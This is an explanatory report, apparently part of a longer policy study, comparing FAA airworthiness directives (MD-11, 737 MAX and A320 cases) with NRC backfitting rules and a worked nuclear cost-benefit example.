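The FAA could argue that the new pilot procedures had reduced the risk in the meantime. But that reduction depended on crews recognizing the problem and responding correctly under pressure, and estimates of how crews will respond are the kind that most need a sensitivity study. The TARAM analysis had shown before the second crash that the fault was extremely dangerous, and the mistake was to rely on an interim remedy whose effect was so uncertain.

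Congress responded in the 2020 certification act. After a fatal airliner accident, the FAA must now report the findings of a TARAM analysis to the relevant congressional committees if a design fault will probably require a directive. This makes it harder for the agency to keep an alarming estimate internal, although the procedure does not give Congress the power to ground the fleet.

### The MD-11 engine mounts

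On November 4, 2025, the left engine broke off a UPS MD-11 freighter during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The MD-11 is a three-engine jet designed by McDonnell Douglas, which later became part of Boeing. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. Because only three people were aboard, the 15 deaths would give an injury ratio of 5.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found fatigue cracks in the outer ring of a bearing at the back of the engine mount. The bearing sits between metal lugs that help hold the engine to the wing. ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026) reports that Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged at an NTSB hearing in May 2026 that, before the crash, their organizations did not realize a broken bearing could lead to broken lugs.

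An operator had first reported a failure to Boeing 23 years earlier. The ring had broken in half and one of the lugs was bent, according to Aviation Week. Boeing recommended replacing the bearing immediately and the surrounding bulkhead at the next major maintenance visit. Investigators found no evidence that Boeing reviewed the case under its continued operational safety process, which would have sent it to an internal safety board and to the FAA.

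By February 2011, Boeing knew of four failures on three airplanes. Each failure began at the same groove in the ring. Boeing described the failures in a service letter to operators but did not treat them as a threat to flight safety. The NTSB observed that the letter did not forbid operators from replacing a bad bearing with another of the same design.

McDonnell Douglas had taken a more serious view in 1980, after an engine fell off a DC-10, the MD-11's predecessor. In a service bulletin that year, the company called failures of this part of the bearing a "safety of flight condition", former crash investigator Jeff Guzzetti told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He questioned whether Boeing's 2011 letter had been strong enough.

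Boeing added a more detailed bearing inspection to the MD-11 maintenance manual but never added it to the FAA-approved maintenance schedule. UPS therefore didn't have to do the inspection, and its mechanics checked the area only for corrosion. UPS says it relied on Boeing's assurances that the bearings posed no danger to flight and that the existing inspections were sufficient. Boeing had given both assurances, but it had also told operators that changes to the bearing inspection were warranted.

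Boeing had already received reports of seven flawed bearings when it persuaded the FAA to extend the interval between required inspections from 19,900 flights to 29,260. Boeing wanted to let airlines combine major maintenance tasks and keep their airplanes in service longer.

The FAA had less information than Boeing. Operators had found ten failures before the crash, but the agency formally received reports of only four, according to STAT Times. FAA officials testified that four reports spread over years would have been too few to reveal a trend, according to NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety*.

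That may be true, but the FAA did not need a trend to see a possible danger. A rare failure can still be an unacceptable risk if it is likely to cause a crash, and four failures without a crash are weak evidence that a crash is unlikely. Even if one failure in six led to the loss of an engine, there would be about an even chance of four failures in a row without losing an engine. The bent lug should have raised the question of what would happen if the lugs broke.

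The mistake with the MD-11 came before any calculation, so a better formula would not have helped. If engineers believe that a failed bearing cannot bring down an airplane, they can classify the hazard as negligible during triage. They then have no reason to calculate the risk, and the two-thirds trigger never applies. The review board's independent engineers may therefore never see a hazard that everyone has misunderstood, because the cases that reach them are ones someone already considers serious.

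A second team could modestly improve the process by checking a sample of the cases that engineers classify as negligible, especially repeated failures in parts that hold an engine or wing in place. This would take some staff time, and the team might share the original engineers' assumptions. Better reporting would also help, but six more reports might not have changed the FAA's mind while it still accepted Boeing's account of what a failed bearing could do.

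After the crash, the FAA grounded the MD-11, DC-10 and MD-10, which led to the discovery of bearing problems on other airplanes, according to AVweb. UPS retired its MD-11s. OPB's *NTSB hearing will probe cause of fiery UPS jet crash that killed 15 in Louisville* (2026) reports that the FAA let the others return to service in May 2026, after Boeing issued new instructions to operators. The NTSB expected to publish its final report in late 2026 or early 2027.

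## Issuing an airworthiness directive and complying with it

When a review board decides that a fault needs a mandatory remedy, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive. Part 39 of the aviation rules (eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*) requires the agency to make two findings first: that a product has an unsafe condition, and that others built to the same type design probably have it too or will develop it. A product here means an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance (installed equipment such as a radio).

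The second finding limits directives to faults that several airplanes are likely to share. If a mechanic leaves a wrench in one engine, the FAA deals with the mechanic and the airline. The FAA can issue a directive when an error in a maintenance manual leads mechanics to overtighten the same bolt on every airplane, because the whole fleet may have the damage.

Each directive is a federal regulation, and the FAA publishes it in the Federal Register as an amendment to section 39.13.

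### Three routes to a directive

Like other federal agencies, the FAA normally has to propose a rule and consider public comments before adopting it. It can skip that step for good cause, for example if waiting would leave people in danger. The FAA can therefore issue a directive in three ways.

| Route | When the public can comment | When the directive takes effect | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
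| Proposed rule | Before the FAA adopts it, often for 45 days | Often 35 days after publication | Cracks near a door on the 737 MAX |
| Immediately adopted rule | After the FAA adopts it | Soon after publication | Overheating on the 737 MAX |
| Emergency directive | After the FAA has sent it to operators | When the operator receives it | Flight-control software on the A320 |

The choice depends mainly on how long the fleet can safely fly with the fault, which the FAA estimates with its risk calculation. If the fleet would take three years to reach the limit, the FAA has time for comments, but if it would take two months, a comment period alone would use up most of that time.

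The FAA published the overheating rule, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026), in February. Crews had reported excessive temperatures in the cabin and flight deck during flight, and the agency adopted the rule at once and asked for comments afterward. The FAA can also skip the comment period when nobody in the United States operates the product, because the rule would burden no American operator.

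### The 737 MAX directives of 2018 to 2020

The FAA issued an emergency directive for the 737 MAX on November 7, 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash. Operators had three days to revise the flight manual. The revision warned pilots that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the nose pitch down repeatedly, and instructed them to respond by switching off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer. The emergency process got a remedy to pilots quickly, but it was a weak one, because the directive did not mention MCAS by name or require any change to the airplane.

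After the second crash, in March 2019, the FAA grounded the MAX with a separate emergency order. It used the slowest of the three routes for the permanent fix. It proposed a directive in August 2020, considered the comments and issued the final version that November. Airlines had to install new flight-control software that compares both angle-of-attack sensors and lets MCAS activate only once per event. They also had to separate some wiring, test the sensors and fly each airplane without passengers before returning it to service.

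The airplanes were grounded while the FAA took comments for months on a fault that had killed 346 people, so the delay cost airlines and Boeing money but did not expose passengers to the fault.

### What a directive contains

A directive on the slow route begins with the FAA's explanation of the problem, its replies to comments and an estimate of the cost. The binding text follows in lettered paragraphs. It identifies the airplanes, describes the unsafe condition and states what operators must do and by when. It also names the FAA manager who can approve a different way of complying.

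A directive usually leaves much of the technical detail to a service bulletin, in which the manufacturer tells operators how to inspect, repair or modify a product. An airline can generally ignore a bulletin, however strongly the manufacturer recommends it, just as airlines could ignore Boeing's 2011 letter on the MD-11's engine mounts. But if a directive incorporates the bulletin, the instructions become law. An airline that has already done the work voluntarily usually doesn't need to repeat it, because directives require operators to act "unless already done".

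The FAA can change a bulletin's instructions when it adopts them in a directive. For instance, if the instructions are to ask Boeing how to repair a crack, the FAA will usually require operators to use a method that it or its authorized representatives have approved. If the bulletin and the directive conflict, the operator must follow the directive.

### Adopting a foreign directive

European authorities, not the FAA, originally approved the Airbus A320, and they still have the main responsibility for correcting its design. When a foreign authority finds an unsafe condition in a design it approved, it notifies the FAA under an agreement between the two governments.

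A foreign directive does not automatically bind American operators. The FAA first makes its own finding that the condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. For a European directive, it then usually issues a short directive of its own that requires the same actions, with a list of exceptions. This saves the agency from repeating all the engineering work, but it makes American passengers depend partly on the quality of another regulator's analysis.

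Foreign regulators depend on the FAA in the same way. The 2026 directive on 737 MAX cracks applies to 1,429 airplanes worldwide, according to Tolomia's *FAA Orders Fuselage Crack Inspections on Boeing 737 Max Jets*. Only 471 are on the US register, so other countries' authorities have to make the inspections binding on the remaining 958.

### The slow route: cracks around a 737 door

The FAA published the crack directive, also titled *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026), on August 6, and it took effect on September 10. It concerns cracks around the forward galley door, a service door near the front of the cabin. A metal sheet called a bear strap reinforces the fuselage around the opening. If cracks in the strap and the fuselage skin grow too long, the structure may no longer withstand the greatest loads expected in service.

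When the FAA proposed the directive in November 2025, nobody had found these cracks on a MAX. The agency proposed it because older 737s had cracked and the MAX had a similar design and build process. The MAX has an amended version of the older 737's type certificate, so the agency could treat the airplanes as sharing a type design.

Boeing said that it sent inspection instructions for older 737s in 2019, that the FAA made them mandatory in 2021, and that the new directive did the same for inspections Boeing had already extended to the MAX, according to ABC News' *FAA orders crack inspections for hundreds of Boeing 737 Max jets* (2026).

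The FAA's own documents complicate this account because they describe two cracking problems in adjacent areas. The August directive covers cracks at the forward upper corner of the door opening, where stress is naturally high. It follows the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024), which covered older 737s. The dates Boeing gave match the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2021), which covers a nearby area where cracks start from sanding marks left on the strap.

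On the same day in November 2025, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) also proposed extending the 2021 inspections to the MAX. The FAA apparently has not finalized the proposal.

| | Cracks at the corner of the opening | Cracks from marks on the strap |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's instructions for older 737s | December 2022 | May 2019 |
| FAA directive for older 737s | April 2024, 1,938 US airplanes | February 2021, 752 US airplanes |
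| Boeing's instructions for the MAX | December 2024 | February 2025 |
| FAA proposal for the MAX | November 2025 | November 2025 |
| FAA directive for the MAX | August 2026, 471 US airplanes | Apparently none yet |

In the three cases that reached a final directive, 17 to 23 months passed between Boeing's first instructions and the date they became binding. Airlines could have started the inspections in the meantime, and some probably did, but none was legally required to.

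Some of the delay improved the 2021 directive. The FAA issued a second proposal because the original inspection instructions gave the wrong thickness for the fuselage skin and the bear strap. Inspectors look for these cracks partly with eddy currents, small electric currents that a crack disturbs. The correct test setting can depend on the metal's thickness, so the error might have made cracks harder to detect.

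### What the inspections cost, and when they are due

Under the August directive, a mechanic first inspects the outside of each MAX's fuselage for existing repairs. The FAA expects this to take one hour and cost $85 per airplane, or $40,035 for the 471 airplanes in the US fleet. Mechanics then have to check repeatedly for cracks, which costs up to $340 per airplane, or $160,140 for the fleet, each time.

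These figures include labor but not repairs, for which the FAA had no firm cost data. They also exclude the income an airline loses when an airplane misses a flight. Inspections for the other set of cracks would cost much more. The FAA estimates $2,465 for each repeat inspection, because mechanics would need 29 hours to examine the strap and frame from the inside.

The deadlines for the August directive appear only in a Boeing bulletin, which the directive makes binding. Readers have to find the bulletin in the FAA's online docket. Where Boeing counted time from the date of its bulletin, the directive requires operators to count from September 10, 2026, which gives them more than 20 extra months.

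The 2021 directive, for example, gives operators of some airplanes until the airplane reaches 15,000 total flights, or 6,000 flights after the directive took effect, whichever is later, to comply. An airplane with 4,000 flights on that date could make 11,000 more before the deadline. One with 12,000 could make 6,000 more, which would take three years at 2,000 flights a year. Engineers count flights because each one pressurizes the fuselage and stretches the metal around the door.

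The Foundation for Aviation Safety objected to the MAX deadlines, asking why airlines could wait so long to look for a crack that would ground an airplane as soon as they found it. The FAA replied that the schedule gives mechanics several chances to find a crack before it becomes dangerous. It said it had based the schedule on findings from the 737 fleet, supporting analysis and the consequences of a long crack.

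The FAA's position is reasonable in principle, because an uninspected airplane, unlike one with a known crack, probably isn't cracked. But it depends on an accurate estimate of how fast cracks grow, and the FAA did not include that estimate in the published directive. The group could therefore question the schedule but had little information to check it against.

### How many directives there are

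These documents don't give a yearly total of FAA directives, but the FAA appears to number them consecutively. Its 2021 crack directive is amendment 39-21396, the 2024 one is 39-22706 and the one from August 2026 is 39-23423. That would mean about 415 directives a year from early 2021 to early 2024, and about 300 a year from then to August 2026.

This is a rough estimate, because some of the numbers may belong to revisions of earlier directives. The decline could mean that airplanes have fewer faults, but the FAA could also be combining more problems in each directive, taking longer to finish directives or requiring stronger grounds to issue one. An airline has to act on only some of the 300, since many concern helicopters, small airplanes or engines that it doesn't own.

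### The fast route: the A320's flight-control software

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark descended without a command from its pilots. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) reports that the descent lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* states that the autopilot stayed on throughout and the airplane lost only a little altitude.

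Airbus traced the danger to the elevator aileron computer, which converts commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of control surfaces on the wings and tail. Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt the data this computer uses. AeroMorning reports that the weakness affected one type of the computer when it ran software version L104, but not when it ran earlier software.

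The October incident was mild, but a later one might have been worse. AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* explains that a corrupted computer could move the elevators (the surfaces that pitch the nose up or down) far enough to exceed the airplane's structural limits.

Airbus sent operators an alert, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the remedy mandatory with an emergency directive on November 28. Airlines had to have a safe computer in each affected airplane before its first flight on November 30, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025). They had less than two days to deal with about 6,000 airplanes, over the US Thanksgiving weekend. The FAA (2026) also sent an emergency directive to all known US owners and operators on November 28.

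Most of the airplanes needed only to have their latest update removed. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reports that mechanics could do this between flights in a few hours at most. Some older airplanes needed new hardware, apparently because mechanics could not load software into their computers without taking them out. After about three days, on December 1, Airbus announced that fewer than 100 of the 6,000 airplanes still needed the work.

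Few defects are this easy to correct. The earlier software was already approved and had flown on thousands of airplanes, so Airbus didn't have to design a new version and show that it was safe before airlines could act. Airlines could also tell from a part number which software each computer had. AI developers sometimes replace a faulty model with an older version too, but this is much harder without a tested older version and a record of who has the faulty one.

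Restoring old software can bring back the problems the update was meant to solve. The authorities accepted that risk for the time being. A follow-up directive from EASA (2026) lists the earlier version, L103+, as acceptable, along with any later version that Airbus approves for installation and that does not have the fault, so airlines can update again once Airbus has a corrected version.

The public could comment only after the emergency requirements had taken effect. The FAA published its emergency directive in the Federal Register on January 5, 2026, and invited comments. EASA (2026) also opened its proposed replacement for comment. Comments at that stage can improve the permanent rule, but they come too late to help an airline that had to cancel flights in November.

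### Complying and proving it

An operator breaks the law each time it flies an airplane that does not meet a directive, even if it does so unknowingly. If an airline misses a deadline by 30 days and keeps flying the airplane five times a day, it commits 150 violations.

To prove that it complied, the operator must also keep a record for each airplane of the directives that apply, how it complied with them and when any repeat inspection is due. The record goes to the new owner when the airplane is sold. The operator of an older airliner with several previous owners may have to track hundreds of directives, some of which require the same inspection every few thousand flights.

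An airplane that is past a directive's deadline may still be allowed to fly to a repair base. Some airlines have standing permission for such flights, and others can apply for a special permit. The FAA can refuse if it thinks the airplane can't make the trip safely.

Anyone may also propose a different way to correct the fault, which the FAA calls an alternative method of compliance. They may propose a different deadline too. In either case, the result must be acceptably safe. The proposal normally goes through the airline's assigned FAA inspector, but only the manager named in the directive, or someone that manager has authorized, can approve it. For Boeing airplanes, the company's authorized unit can approve many alternative repairs.

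A directive applies to every airplane it lists, even if someone has already altered or repaired the affected part. If the alteration prevents the operator from following the instructions, the operator must ask for an alternative method and either show that the alteration removed the danger or propose another way to deal with it.

Many older 737s have winglets (upturned wingtips that save fuel) under a supplemental type certificate. The winglet supplier told the FAA that the winglets would not affect the door inspections. The FAA agreed and wrote this into the 2024 directive, so airlines did not have to request an alternative method of compliance.

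The same directive shows how an exact requirement can cause trouble. Boeing's bulletin accepted existing repairs only if they matched the version of a repair manual dated March 10, 2020. Four airlines asked the FAA to accept later versions, and three of them pointed out that the manual might change and that mechanics don't have access to old copies. A repair made to a newer, better version would have required special approval. The FAA changed the directive to accept later approved versions.

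Southwest had asked for a more general concession in its comments on the proposal that became the 2021 directive. It wanted the FAA to accept a standard repair as an alternative to some of the required work. The FAA refused because nobody had yet approved the repair for that purpose, but said Boeing could issue one approval for all operators if the repair proved acceptable.

### Southwest's missed inspections

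In March 2007, Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed repeat inspections for fuselage cracks on some of its older 737s. A 2004 directive required the inspections. According to the FAA, Southwest had flown 46 airplanes on 59,791 flights without them between June 2006 and March 2007.

Southwest told the FAA about the problem but kept flying the airplanes for about eight more days, making another 1,451 flights. It later found cracks in six of the 46 airplanes. The FAA had a program that let airlines report their own violations without a penalty, but only if they stopped the violation at once, which Southwest had not done.

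The FAA's oversight had also failed. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA supervisor who oversaw Southwest's maintenance had let the airplanes keep flying and encouraged the airline to use the self-reporting program. Two other FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, which held a hearing in April 2008.

The FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty against Southwest and settled for $7.5 million in 2009. At the time, an airline could be fined up to $25,000 for each violation, so the theoretical maximum for all 61,242 flights was about $1.5 billion, roughly 200 times the settlement. Treating each flight as a separate violation gives the FAA a very strong bargaining position, but the actual penalty is left to negotiation.

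### American's MD-80s

After the Southwest case became public, the FAA ordered a check of how well airlines were complying with directives. Inspectors soon found problems at American Airlines, which had about 300 MD-80 twin-engine jets.

A 2006 directive required airlines to inspect and secure a bundle of electrical wires in the wheel well by March 5, 2008. Wires that rub against the structure can lose their insulation and spark, which could start a fire or ignite vapor in a nearby fuel tank.

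American had done the work, but not exactly as the instructions required. The discrepancies included the spacing of the ties holding the wires together and the direction some clips faced. The airline checked its airplanes in late March, and FAA inspectors then found that some still did not comply. In April, American grounded its whole MD-80 fleet and canceled more than 3,000 flights in less than a week, disrupting the plans of about 250,000 passengers.

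In 2010, the FAA proposed a $24.2 million penalty against American, alleging that it had flown 286 MD-80s on 14,278 flights while the airplanes did not comply with the directive. That is about $1,700 a flight, compared with about $170 a flight in the penalty first proposed for Southwest, although Southwest had missed its inspections altogether and some of its airplanes had cracks.

American argued that its airplanes had been safe all along and that the discrepancies were technical. Most of the discrepancies may well have been. But the FAA had good reason not to let an airline decide for itself which ones affected safety. A mechanic usually can't tell why an engineer chose a particular spacing, and wires that look secure can still rub when the airplane vibrates.

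It is less clear whether the FAA should have given American a few more days. The fleet had flown for months with imperfectly secured wires, so the extra risk from fixing the airplanes in stages was probably small. The FAA could have considered a short extension as an alternative method of compliance. But it had just faced public criticism for letting Southwest fly 46 airplanes under a similar informal arrangement, and neither the agency nor the airline was in a good position to ask for patience.

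### Directives that are hard to follow exactly

A joint team of FAA and industry specialists reviewed the American case in 2009. One of the team's main concerns was that service bulletins mixed steps essential to safety with ordinary workshop instructions. When the FAA incorporated a whole bulletin in a directive, every step became law, including routine ones like opening an access panel. A mechanic who used a different but equally good method could put the airline in violation.

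The team recommended that manufacturers identify which steps correct the unsafe condition. It also wanted airlines to have more say while manufacturers were drafting bulletins, and the FAA to decide faster when an airline couldn't follow an instruction.

The FAA later adopted the first idea, and manufacturers can now label steps "required for compliance". An airline must follow those steps exactly or get approval for an alternative method. It can do the other steps using its normal maintenance practices, as long as it still completes the labeled ones and leaves the airplane airworthy. Boeing's bulletins for the 737 door cracks are divided similarly. One document contains the requirements, which the directive makes binding, and a separate service bulletin gives guidance on how to do the work.

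This has not removed all the confusion. United asked the FAA whether smoothing out minor damage on a MAX, within the repair manual's limits, counts as a "repair" under the crack directive. The FAA answered that it does, and that such an airplane might need more frequent inspections. According to the FAA, Sun Country commented on another 737 directive that it worried an important note about approved repairs was "hidden" in the required instructions.

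Sun Country had also asked the FAA to combine the two sets of door inspections on older 737s. The areas are adjacent, and a repair in one can affect the inspections in the other, so the airline saw a real chance that someone would overlook a requirement. The FAA refused because the two directives address different unsafe conditions. It did agree to let airlines make a single request for an alternative method of compliance that covered both. That reduces the paperwork after a mechanic finds a crack, but airlines still have to keep two inspection schedules.

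Labeling the essential steps also makes it more important for manufacturers to choose them correctly. In the MD-11 case, Boeing misjudged what a broken bearing could do. If its engineers made a similar mistake while writing a bulletin, they could leave an important step unlabeled, and an airline could change that step without seeking approval. The FAA reviews a bulletin before making it mandatory and could catch the error, but it often relies on the manufacturer's analysis to know which steps matter.

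## Ordering changes at reactors already licensed

The FAA can order a repair once it finds that an unsafe condition is likely to exist in other airplanes of the same design. The NRC can also order changes to a reactor it has licensed. But if the plant already meets its requirements and is adequately safe, the NRC must usually show that the change would improve safety substantially and be worth its cost.

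Before ordering a change, the NRC often asks owners for information. Owners must also report certain events, defects and failures to comply with the rules. When a fault at one plant could exist at others, the agency can send a bulletin or a generic letter to many owners at once. According to the NRC's backfitting guidelines, Section 50.54(f) of its regulations requires owners to answer requests for information, whether sent to one plant or many. The answers help the agency decide whether to change a license.

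A letter does not change the license by itself, but if the owner makes a written commitment in its reply, the NRC can later enforce that commitment without weighing the cost. Orders and new regulations bind the owner whether or not it agrees.

### The backfit rule, step by step

A backfit can be a change to a plant's equipment or design, or to the procedures and organization needed to run it. Under eCFR's *Backfitting*, which contains section 50.109, the NRC has to work through roughly these questions:

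1. **Is the demand new?** A demand counts as a backfit if it comes from a new or amended regulation, or from NRC staff interpreting a regulation differently than before. For an operating plant, the comparison generally starts from the date of its license.
2. **Does the plant need the change for adequate protection of the public?** If so, the NRC must require it, whatever it costs.
3. **Does the plant need the change to comply with its license, an existing rule or order, or the owner's written commitments?** If so, the NRC can require it without a cost-benefit analysis.
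4. **If neither applies, would the change substantially increase overall protection?** If not, the NRC can't require it.
5. **Does the added protection justify the cost at that plant?** The NRC has to count indirect costs too, such as the income the owner loses while the reactor is shut down.

For the last two questions, the agency considers nine factors where relevant, including the change in risk to the public, the radiation dose to workers, and the possibility that new equipment will make the plant more complicated to run. For example, a backup pump might help in one kind of accident but also add valves that operators could leave in the wrong position.

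To skip the analysis for a change it considers necessary, the NRC must document its objectives and its reasons for using an exception. In an emergency, it can act first and write the explanation afterward. The owner can ordinarily choose how to comply. For example, if two kinds of barrier would both protect a pump from flooding, the owner can install the cheaper one.

The rule does not define "adequate protection" numerically. The NRC can redefine what level of protection is adequate, and the cost test does not apply when it does. The agency therefore has a lot of freedom if its commissioners conclude that an old standard is no longer good enough.

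The exception for adequate protection has its present form because of a lawsuit. The NRC adopted an earlier version of the rule in 1985, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 1987 in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* because it left open whether the agency could consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The court allowed the NRC to weigh costs only for improvements beyond that level. The agency adopted a revised rule in 1988, which NRC (1998) described as substantially unchanged since then.

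The compliance exception can lead to a different kind of dispute. Suppose an NRC reviewer agreed in 2005 that a wall would protect a pump from flooding. In 2025, another reviewer reads the same regulation and decides the wall is too low. The owner will call this a new interpretation and expect a cost-benefit analysis. The reviewer may answer that the plant never complied, so no analysis is needed.

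A sensible way to settle this is to find out why the first reviewer accepted the wall. If the owner's drawings gave the wrong height, the NRC approved a wall that did not exist, and the owner should correct the error. If both reviewers had the same facts and judged them differently, the second is asking for a new standard. Without that distinction, the staff could avoid the cost test whenever they changed their minds.

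### A worked cost-benefit example

To compare safety with cost, the NRC puts a dollar value on radiation dose. It measures the total dose to a population in person-rem, so if 1,000 people each receive 2 rem, the total is 2,000 person-rem.

NRC (2022) values each person-rem of radiation dose avoided at $5,200, in 2014 dollars. The agency multiplied $9 million, its estimate of what society would pay to prevent one death, by a risk of 0.00058 cancer deaths per person-rem. The previous value, from 1995, was $2,000. Analysts can repeat a calculation with $2,600 and $7,800 to see whether the result changes. The NRC has guidance on using a higher value for rare accidents in which some people receive large doses.

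Suppose a plant with 20 years left on its license has one chance in 100,000 each year of an accident that would expose the surrounding population to 2 million person-rem. A new cooling system would cost $4 million and halve that chance.

1. **Reduction in accident frequency:** 0.00001 × 0.5 = 0.000005 a year.
2. **Dose avoided:** 0.000005 × 2 million × 20 = 200 person-rem.
3. **Value of the dose avoided:** 200 × $5,200 = $1.04 million.

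The reduction in radiation dose alone does not justify the system's $4 million cost. Even at the high value of $7,800 per person-rem, that reduction is worth only $1.56 million. But an accident could also make homes and farmland unusable. If the property damage would be $50 billion, the system avoids an expected $5 million in damage over 20 years. Adding this to the base dose benefit of $1.04 million gives a total benefit of $6.04 million.

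Many of those benefits are years away, so analysts discount them. The table uses rates of 3 and 7 percent, which the NRC also used to estimate the savings from its 2026 licensing proposal. All amounts are in the same year's dollars.

| Expected benefit over 20 years | No discount | 3 percent | 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation dose avoided | $1.04 million | $0.77 million | $0.55 million |
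| Property damage avoided | $5.00 million | $3.72 million | $2.65 million |
| Total | $6.04 million | $4.49 million | $3.20 million |

The cooling system passes at 3 percent but fails at 7 percent. The accident frequency matters even more, because if the true chance were one in a million, every figure in the table would be a tenth as large and the system would fail by a wide margin. Engineers have to estimate these frequencies from models because no plant runs long enough to measure them.

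The installation may also expose workers to radiation. The NRC would count a total dose of 20 person-rem as a cost of $104,000. The workers would certainly receive this dose, whereas the accident would probably never happen.

The increase in protection must be substantial as well as worth its cost. An inexpensive change could pass the cost test and still fail because it adds too little protection. The rule doesn't define "substantial", so two careful analysts could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the NRC may act.

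### The orders after Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The NRC then ordered changes at American plants. It justified three of the orders in different ways, according to an NRC comparison of its backfit decisions.

| Order | Legal basis | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable containment vents (2012) | Adequate protection | No cost-benefit case needed |
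| Instruments for spent fuel pools (2012) | Administrative exemption, for a significant safety improvement | Qualitative |
| Vents that also work in a severe accident (2013) | Substantial improvement that justifies its cost | Quantitative and qualitative |

A containment vent lets operators release pressure before it damages the building around the reactor. The NRC treated a reliable vent as part of adequate protection. Its 2013 order also required that vents be able to work after the fuel had begun to melt, when the gas passing through them would be much hotter and more radioactive. The agency treated that extra capability as an improvement beyond adequate protection and made a cost-benefit case for it.

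In the 2013 case, the NRC relied on both numbers and defense in depth, the principle that a plant should have several independent layers of protection in case one fails unexpectedly. This principle is reasonable to consider, because a risk model can't include a failure nobody has thought of. But considering it makes the cost test less strict, since the agency can add an argument with no dollar value when the numbers fall short.

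The order requiring instruments that show the water level in spent fuel pools is harder to fit into the rule. Used fuel has to stay under water, but the value of an instrument is difficult to calculate because it helps only if operators act on what it shows. The commissioners relied on an administrative exemption, which is not one of the exceptions in section 50.109. In effect, they set their own rule aside for a change they considered important. If the agency can exempt itself from the cost test, owners have less certainty than the text of the rule suggests.

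### How the burden compares with aviation

The legal test for an airworthiness directive does not include cost, although the FAA estimates what each one will cost. An airline can't keep flying an airplane with an unsafe condition by showing that the repair is too expensive. In this respect, a directive resembles an NRC order based on adequate protection.

The agencies differ more when the existing design is already acceptable. The FAA can't use a directive just to make a safe airplane safer. It has to write a general rule, as it did when it required manufacturers to review their fuel tanks. The NRC can order an improvement at a single safe plant, but only if the improvement passes the backfit test.

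The NRC's cost test can also give a different result from the FAA's guideline of 3 expected deaths over the remaining life of a large airliner fleet. In the worked example, 200 person-rem corresponds to about 0.12 expected cancer deaths at one plant, or about 11 if all 95 operating reactors had the same weakness. That risk in an airliner fleet would be well above the FAA's guideline, whatever the repair cost. The NRC would still have to compare costs and benefits, unless it found that the plants lacked adequate protection or violated an existing requirement.

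### Protecting owners, or protecting old standards

The NRC argues that its backfitting process provides discipline and predictability and makes good use of its own resources and the owners'. An owner spends billions of dollars on a plant because the NRC has approved the design. If each new reviewer could demand a different kind of pump, the approval would be worth much less. Frequent changes can also reduce safety, because the plant's staff have to install, test and learn to use each one while running the reactor.

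The cost test also makes the NRC set priorities. If the agency required every improvement that offered some benefit, owners might spend $4 million protecting against a rare accident and delay work on a more likely one. The NRC is more likely to notice this if it has to estimate the benefit first.

Critics can reply that the rule protects old standards. A company applying to build a new reactor has to meet current regulations, but the NRC may have to show that each improvement is worth its cost before applying the same standard to an old plant. Changing a finished plant usually costs more than building it differently from the start, so a feature required in every new plant can fail the cost test at an old one.

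A plant's age also affects the benefits. With five years left on its license, the plant in the example would gain only $1.51 million from the new cooling system, even without discounting. That is a good reason not to rebuild the plant if it will soon close, but not if the owner is likely to renew the license. Over 40 years, the benefit would be about $4.03 million at a 7 percent discount rate, just enough to cover the cost. An analyst who counts only the years left on the current license can therefore reject a change that would be worthwhile over the plant's actual life.

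The exceptions address part of this criticism, because a plant must be adequately safe regardless of cost. Improvements that are not quite necessary for adequate safety are harder to judge. The cost test is a good way to choose among them if the accident estimates are sound, but it is much less useful if the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten. In that case, the decision depends mostly on how much weight the commissioners give to defense in depth.

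### The limits proposed in 2025 and 2026

In Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump accuses the NRC of trying to protect Americans from remote risks without enough regard for the cost. The order directs the agency to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction is underway.

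The instruction addresses a real problem, because a change that may take an engineer a week on paper can delay the whole project once workers have poured the concrete. The instruction does not cover reactors that are already running.

The NRC responded in July 2026 with a proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Part of it concerns certified designs, which the agency approves once so that several plants can use them. The NRC can currently change a certified design on any of seven grounds, including to make plants more alike. The proposal would remove that ground and keep the other six, so the agency could still act on a safety problem.

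Before the NRC orders a change at just one plant with a certified design, it must currently consider whether special circumstances outweigh any loss of safety from making that plant different from the others. The proposal would also remove the need for this comparison, but the NRC would still need special circumstances to order the change.

The NRC licensed most of today's reactors under an older system without certified designs, so neither change would affect them. Even for new plants, the new threshold seems modest, given that the order called for stringent thresholds.

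A second proposal could matter more to existing plants. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that it would update how the NRC sets new or revised requirements for existing facilities and revise the rules for reporting defects and nonemergency events. Such reports are one way the agency learns that a change may be necessary. Comments on what appears to be the same proposal were due by November 9, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Regs Get a Speedy Green Light for Reactor Reviews*. The executive order's deadline for final rules was only two weeks later.

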